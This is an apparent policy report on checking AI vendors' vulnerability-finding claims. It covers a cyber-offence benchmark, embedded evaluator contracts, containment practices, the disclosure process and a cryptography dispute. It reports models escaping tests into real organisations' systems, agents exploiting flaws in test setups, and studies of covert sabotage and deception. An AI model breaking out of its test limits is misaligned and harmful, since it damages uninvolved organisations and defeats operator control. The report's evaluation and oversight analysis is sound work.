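Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does most of its business with the US government, tested 18 American and Chinese models in the summer. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks them on a Cyber Weapon Index, which is the average of two scores:

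- **Vulnerability research.** The model searches compiled programs for flaws without seeing the source code. An easy test has planted flaws in a small amount of code, and a difficult one requires the model to find zero-days in a much larger amount.
- **Kill chain attainment.** The model attacks a live corporate network, both with and without login details. It earns points for getting through seven stages, from scouting the network to controlling the domain, the system that manages the network's accounts.

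Claude Mythos came first, with 74 for vulnerability research and 86 for the network attack, so its index, the average of the two, was 80. A model that scored 100 and 60 would have the same index but be much better at finding flaws. An agency checking a claim about vulnerabilities should therefore look at the vulnerability research score alone. That score is useful because agencies buy a lot of software without its source code, and CISA's scans of code repositories would not cover that software.

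Booz Allen scored the models from network traffic and server logs, not from the models' own accounts. Logs are good evidence that a model took over a network, but they are less useful for zero-days, because someone still has to reproduce each flaw and check that it matters. The score also can't show what share of the flaws in the difficult test a model found, because nobody knows how many the code contains.

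The most useful outside criticism comes from Sanabria's *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). He was puzzled that the text credited only one model with completing the whole attack, while a chart showed five reaching the objective. He guessed that a model had to succeed reliably to get full credit. In a second round of tests, GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos in succeeding reliably, and three models succeeded occasionally, including the open-weight GLM-5.2.

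Sanabria liked the simple design and thought its Windows network resembled those of many companies that criminals attack. But he wanted to know what the attacks cost, since a price in the tens of thousands of dollars might deter criminals. He also assumed nobody was defending the network, although the published method didn't make this clear.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. In its report, the firm urges the United States to speed up work on AI for cyber attack and defence, which would bring it business. The results may still be right, and they are broadly consistent with AISI's finding that models can take over weakly defended networks. The firm's predictions deserve more caution. According to Sanabria, the firm expects every model to do very well on both tests within six months.

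### What the evaluators' contracts allow

In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies, where they can see records that an outside tester can't. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Both companies had promised this kind of access in September.

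OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It covers METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research and Transluce, which study misbehaviour by AI models, and Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally. The table draws partly on OpenAI's descriptions of the work, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Access |
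|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI is speeding up the company's research | Workspace, company equipment and internal tools for six METR employees |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a second study of its monitoring is planned | Model checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records |
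| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and researchers, for six people over four months |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks |
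| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

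Payment arrangements vary among outside evaluators. METR reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Transluce is also working unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

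Outside evaluators' right to publish has improved most at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could veto METR's reviews under earlier terms but had made no redactions. Under the October agreement, Anthropic has no veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still require redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

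In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore knew how much they had to take on METR's word.

OpenAI's evaluators work under several restrictions:

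- OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Apollo's agreement doesn't let it do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings.
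- OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. It also decides whether to grant their requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable when a report describes an unpatched flaw. But an agency writing its own contract should limit the delay, or the vendor could postpone a bad result until after it launches the model.

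None of these five agreements, as the companies and evaluators have described them, covers a vendor's claims about finding vulnerabilities. METR's access at Anthropic might be broad enough to include them, but METR's November report was about AI speeding up research. The restriction on internal models would also seriously hinder this kind of check. OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it announced in August that the model might be at its Critical level, so an evaluator with Transluce's terms could have tested the claim but not published the result.

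### How an auditor could check a vulnerability count

An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could examine the findings that the company doesn't pass on to outside reviewers. By November, about 30,600 candidate findings had not reached the company's public ledger. Many may be duplicates or still waiting for review, but outsiders can't tell.

An auditor could draw 100 of these candidates at random and trace what happened to each. If all 100 were absent for a good reason, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the whole group, or roughly 900 candidates, were absent without one. The auditor could also read the ledger's withdrawn entries and separate false reports from corrected typos, and use the logs of the original scans to count how many runs failed and how often Anthropic's staff had helped the model.

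Redactions would harm this kind of audit less than they harmed METR's report. An auditor can publish the share of findings that were real, or the number of failed runs, without revealing any unpatched flaw. The contract should let the vendor redact technical details but not summary figures.

### The complaint about small evaluators

In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that critics argue Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. They ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms instead.

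*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would generally treat having lived with or dated the people they audit as a conflict of interest.

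METR tries to stay independent partly by relying on donations and refusing any from employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to disclose conflicts of interest that it can't avoid. These rules reduce its financial dependence on the companies, but they don't address social ties or give METR any authority. Britain's AISI helps fund METR, so an agency shouldn't treat the two as entirely separate sources of evidence.

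Outside evaluators also need expertise in how AI models are developed and tested, which an ordinary security firm may lack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some serious failures arise long before a company has a finished model, so evaluators need to follow its development from inside. Anthropic also wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being evaluated.

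That argument is much weaker for claims about vulnerabilities, because many security firms can reproduce a memory error or judge whether an attacker could reach it. Anthropic already pays several of them to do so. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also thinks that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view about the risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, a claim that 94.2% of reviewed flaws are real is quite easy to check. An agency could have a security firm check the flaws and bring in a specialist evaluator only for questions about the model itself.

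Any outside firm would also have to protect what it learns. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that others probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. A firm storing details of hundreds of unpatched flaws would be a more tempting target.

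### When a test reaches someone else's systems

Johnson reports that models from several AI companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and that many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Testing can therefore harm people who never agreed to take part, even when an independent evaluator runs it. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations had found no such break-ins by the end of August.

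In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits set by its operator. Suppose a model has permission to attack a copy of the benefits website but attacks a code-hosting service instead. That would be a control incident even if it did no damage. The agencies would not count it as one if the model had followed instructions planted by an outsider. They also want testers to define and record near misses.

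Several of the practices apply directly to anyone checking a vendor's claim:

- Where possible, let the agent reach only an approved list of network addresses, through a gateway that the testers monitor.
- Use disposable machines, and give the agent only the access that its task requires.
- State the limits of the task in the agent's instructions.
- Build a way to stop the agent quickly.
- Assume that the agent will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the test setup.

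AISI's Zero Energy test shows why it is sensible to turn off internet access. A misconfigured router made the test easier, but it didn't expose anybody else because internet access was off. If the vendor hosts the model, testers can let the harness contact the vendor's servers while keeping the machines the model controls offline.

The agencies also advise testers to try out their controls with both people and AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop recommended combining AI monitoring with human oversight and technical barriers.

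If something goes wrong, the agencies want testers to preserve the evidence, shut down the activity and strengthen containment before resuming. Testers should also work with the affected organisations, notify the government and share information publicly. A test may involve an agency, a vendor and an outside firm, and each could assume another is watching the logs. Their contract should name who monitors the agent, who can stop it and who must contact a victim.

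The agencies encourage AI developers to work with independent external auditors. Johnson describes the auditors' job as assessing a company's controls and monitoring, so an auditor could approve a company's test environment without checking any of the vulnerabilities its model had reported. An agency that wants the vulnerabilities checked as well as the controls and monitoring assessed would have to write both tasks into the contract.

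## Whether the agencies themselves are independent

When an agency tests a model on its own targets and judges the results itself, the public has to trust the agency instead of the vendor. But the agency has its own interests, and may want to keep a useful flaw secret. It may also be so short of staff that it ends up relying on the vendor.

### The NSA's two roles

The NSA protects the government's classified and military networks and also breaks into foreign ones. A zero-day in a popular router threatens the networks the agency protects and helps the agency get into the ones it spies on. Patching the router removes that threat, but the agency also loses a way into foreign networks.

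This conflict could distort a report on an AI model. Suppose the NSA tests a model that finds 40 serious flaws in software used around the world. If the agency plans to exploit ten of them, it has a reason to report only 30, or to publish nothing. It might also stress how dangerous the model is if it wants more influence over AI companies. There is no public evidence that the NSA has distorted a finding about an AI model, but its benchmark is classified, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it did.

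The NSA's record gives some support to both its critics and its defenders. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 convinced many cryptographers that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had approved as a standard. NIST withdrew the generator the next year. But *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) reports that the NSA's own hackers considered some zero-days so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers.

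The best reason to rely on the NSA is its skill. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the top models. That is probably an overstatement, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but few other agencies employ people to write exploits.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and it isn't clear why it keeps this quiet. If the NSA's tests can delay a product, a mistaken result could cost a company a great deal, and outsiders couldn't spot the mistake because the process is secret.

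### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, law enforcement or military operations. The White House published the current charter on 15 November 2017, partly in response to allegations that major attacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The best-known example is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows. Hackers leaked it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world.

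The process has four main steps:

1. An agency finds a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. As *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains, it submits a description to the secretariat, a role the NSA fills.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies, which have five business days to respond.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury.
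4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

The agencies weigh how many people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how valuable it is for intelligence. Several agencies with defensive or commercial interests have a vote, which is a real check on the NSA. But the NSA runs the secretariat and takes part in the decisions. International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports a complaint from a researcher at the firm Core Security that the board had no members from private organisations.

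The process also has a weak legal basis. *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (FCW, 2017) quotes Andi Wilson of the think tank New America as saying that it was "policy not law" and that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Senators introduced a bill in May 2017 to write the process into law, but Congress did not pass it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pointed out that the procedure for granting exceptions is classified.

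### Whether it covers flaws found by AI

The charter predates today's AI models, and nothing in its basic test depends on how somebody found a flaw. It matters more who found the flaw and what they have promised. Four cases show the difference:

- NSA staff run Mythos and find a zero-day in a commercial router. This is an ordinary case for the process.
- CISA finds a flaw in an open-source library and plans to report it immediately. The flaw might skip the process, because the charter makes an exception for flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) covers this and the charter's other caveats.
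- Anthropic finds a flaw and tells the NSA under a confidentiality agreement. The charter exempts flaws when such an agreement limits what the government can disclose.
- CISA finds a missing access check in the disability benefits website. No outside company needs to know, so the website's owner can simply fix it.

The third case is the most worrying. In Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the exception because nondisclosure agreements are reportedly very common in this field. They are now likely to be common between AI companies and the government too, since Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. If an agreement meant to protect a company's model is drafted too broadly, it could also keep the model's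 findings out of the process. The company could still report the flaws to the maintainers itself, unless it had agreed not to.

AI also weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret. A flaw is most useful to an agency while nobody else can find it. If a model can find one for a few thousand dollars, a rival government with a similar model probably can too, and the software's users stay exposed for as long as the agency keeps the flaw secret.

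The process, in which officials from ten or so agencies discuss each flaw, also could not handle the number of flaws that AI models are finding. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal 2023. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, about 130 times as many. Daniel, who helped run the process as White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, and Healey argue that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires the government to change it.

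### The December dispute over cryptography

In December 2026, the government and the AI companies jointly asked the public to trust a claim about cryptography that nobody outside those organizations could check. Cryptography is the use of mathematical methods to keep data private and prove who sent it.

Anthropic had earlier published cryptographic findings that outsiders could examine. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify. It runs in a few hours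 against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can check that it recovers secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only makes an attack faster. A computer-checked proof can help, but a human expert still has to check that it proves the right theorem.

On 30 November, Anthropic published further papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers found them interesting but saw no threat to systems in use.

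The December warning was about other findings, which nobody has published. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day. An academic cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

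A day later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said that Google had paused too, that Anthropic had been waiting since October, and that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances and give it a "first look" at significant findings. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

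In a joint statement posted on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they didn't mention a pause.

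Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or explained whether the flaws break those standards or only weaken their underlying assumptions. The statement from NIST (2026), which sets civilian cryptography standards, clarified little. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, independent security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) notes that the statement named no algorithms and apparently addressed only Anthropic's published papers.

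People therefore had to work from clues, several of which Soghoian collected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that an ordinary computer might be able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

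Schneier's warning matters because cryptography described as "broken" can still be impractical to attack. The best published attack on P-256 needs about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if a new attack needed only 2^110 steps, which is about 260,000 times faster. But a computer that made a billion billion steps per second would still need around 41 million years to find one key.

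### What the dispute shows about the NSA

The warning is some evidence that the NSA takes its protective role seriously, because the agency will find it harder to read people's messages if they abandon weak encryption. But the NSA aimed its advice mainly at sensitive US government networks, and it gave other users few details to help them judge how quickly to act.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, it might have had its own reasons to keep the companies quiet. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, and there is no public evidence that it knew.

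A temporary pause could have been reasonable, so the NSA may have had no hidden motive. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Soghoian's main objection is that foreign companies can do the same research, since there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

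The "first look" could cause more lasting problems. The NSA would learn of a weakness before the people who rely on the system did, and might exploit it in the meantime. If the companies shared the weakness under a confidentiality agreement, it might never go through the disclosure process.

The companies could have made their claim easier to check without revealing the method. If the attack works in practice on shorter keys, outside cryptographers could create a new short key pair and ask the companies to recover the private key. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the attack is real, though not of how it performs on full-length keys. The companies could also have published a hash of their findings on the day they reported them to the government. Once the details came out, people could have used the hash to work out how long the government had known.

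### The government's relations with Anthropic

Anthropic makes the model that most of these checks focus on. In 2026 the US government was a customer and an opponent of the company, and it restricted the company's products.

According to The CyberWire, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had insisted during contract negotiations on limits to development related to surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still in a lawsuit over this in April, when the NSA was reportedly using Mythos. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met senior White House officials, and both sides called the meeting "productive".

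Government policy remained contradictory over the summer. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A week later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models. By July CISA was using Mythos to scan government code.

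Each of these relationships could bias a finding in either direction:

| The government's role | Why officials might overstate what the model can do | Why they might understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | To justify adopting it | To negotiate a lower price, or to hide a useful tool from adversaries |
| Opponent in the military dispute | To portray the company as dangerous | To show that the military can manage without it |
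| Source of restrictions | To justify the restrictions | To justify lifting them |

None of this means that officials biased a finding. Senator Warner made his claim about Mythos and the classified systems on 11 June, one day before the export controls. The timing could be a coincidence, or the same test results may have alarmed everyone who heard about them, which would be a good reason for controls.

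These pressures act on different people, so they don't cancel out. A CISA team that spent months getting access to Mythos may want to show that the wait was worthwhile, while a Commerce official may have to defend a ban. NIST's AI testing centre is in an especially awkward position because NIST belongs to the Commerce Department. An agency could reduce the risk by keeping its testers out of decisions about buying or restricting the model, and by listing its dealings with the vendor in its report.

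### Staff and money

CISA has less reason than the NSA to hide a flaw, since its job is defence. It may still be reluctant to embarrass the agencies whose code it scans, but its bigger problem is capacity. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649 and its budget by about $495 million, to roughly $2.4 billion. Congress decides the final budget, but CISA had already lost more than a third of its workforce by the spring of 2026.

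The executive order was meant to help by expanding cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme that the administration launched in December 2025 with a target of about 1,000 people. By early June the programme had brought in 10, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). At four hours each, those 10 people would need more than six years to check the 31,590 findings that Anthropic's outside firms had not reviewed by November.

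The order also relies on existing funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the vulnerability clearinghouse in fiscal 2027, and that it was unclear what resources the benchmarking would get.

The NSA's headquarters, by contrast, houses tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors, according to VandeHei. The NSA therefore has far more capacity to test models than the agency whose main job is to get flaws fixed, but it also has the strongest reason to keep those flaws secret.

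A staff shortage can bias results even when everyone is honest. A small team is more likely to use the vendor's harness, accept the vendor's severity ratings and ask the vendor's engineers for help. It will also check fewer of the reports itself.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is the easiest of the four bodies to criticise because it publishes so much about its tests. AISI itself disclosed the misconfigured router in Zero Energy and the Windows defences that were off. It is also further from the US government's disputes with Anthropic, so its results are a useful comparison when an American agency has a stake in the result.

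AISI depends on companies voluntarily giving it access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. A company that disliked a result could delay access next time or offer a weaker version. This gives AISI a reason to soften its results, though no public evidence suggests that it has done so.

AISI also belongs to a government with interests of its own. Its parent department promotes AI investment in Britain, and the British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. In 2018, GCHQ published an outline of its process for deciding which flaws to disclose. AISI therefore has some connection to an agency that exploits flaws, though AISI has a much better record of publishing than the NSA.

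### Who can check the agencies

Three kinds of body can examine these tests with access that the public doesn't have.

Inspectors general investigate agencies from within. The NSA has its own, Homeland Security's covers CISA, and Commerce's covers NIST's testing centre. They can demand records and interview staff, so Homeland Security's could find out how many of Mythos' reports CISA confirmed. But the president can remove most inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

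GAO, Congress's auditor, is more independent of the president than the agencies are. It has already examined CISA's network monitoring, and a review of CISA's AI scanning would be a natural next step. GAO has had more difficulty getting information from intelligence agencies.

Congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents. The intelligence committees can also see classified results, so they could ask the NSA for the report behind Warner's claim. But their members often can't tell the public what they learn, and they have few technical staff who could judge whether a test was sound.

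It is unclear whether any of these bodies has reviewed the agencies' use of AI to find flaws. CISA got access to Mythos only in June, and a GAO review often takes a year or more. An auditor could check a random sample of the reports, without repeating the scans, and compare the results with what the agency told its leaders.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would make the government's part in testing more formal. None was law as of 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how they would do this:

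| | Status | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised proposal from Representative Lori Trahan | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

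The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most for checks on vulnerability claims, because an evaluator inside a company could see failed runs and discarded reports as well as the announced successes. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and models are improving much faster than that. The MONITOR Act would give the government more leverage before release, because a developer could no longer decline to take part and launch anyway.

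New powers would also give a regulator a reason to play down what a model can do if it had approved the model and attackers later used it, or to exaggerate what the model can do if it had blocked it. The regulator would also be in the department that imposed the June export controls. Congress could reduce the risk of bias by giving the evaluators their own budget and the right to publish summary results without the regulator's permission.
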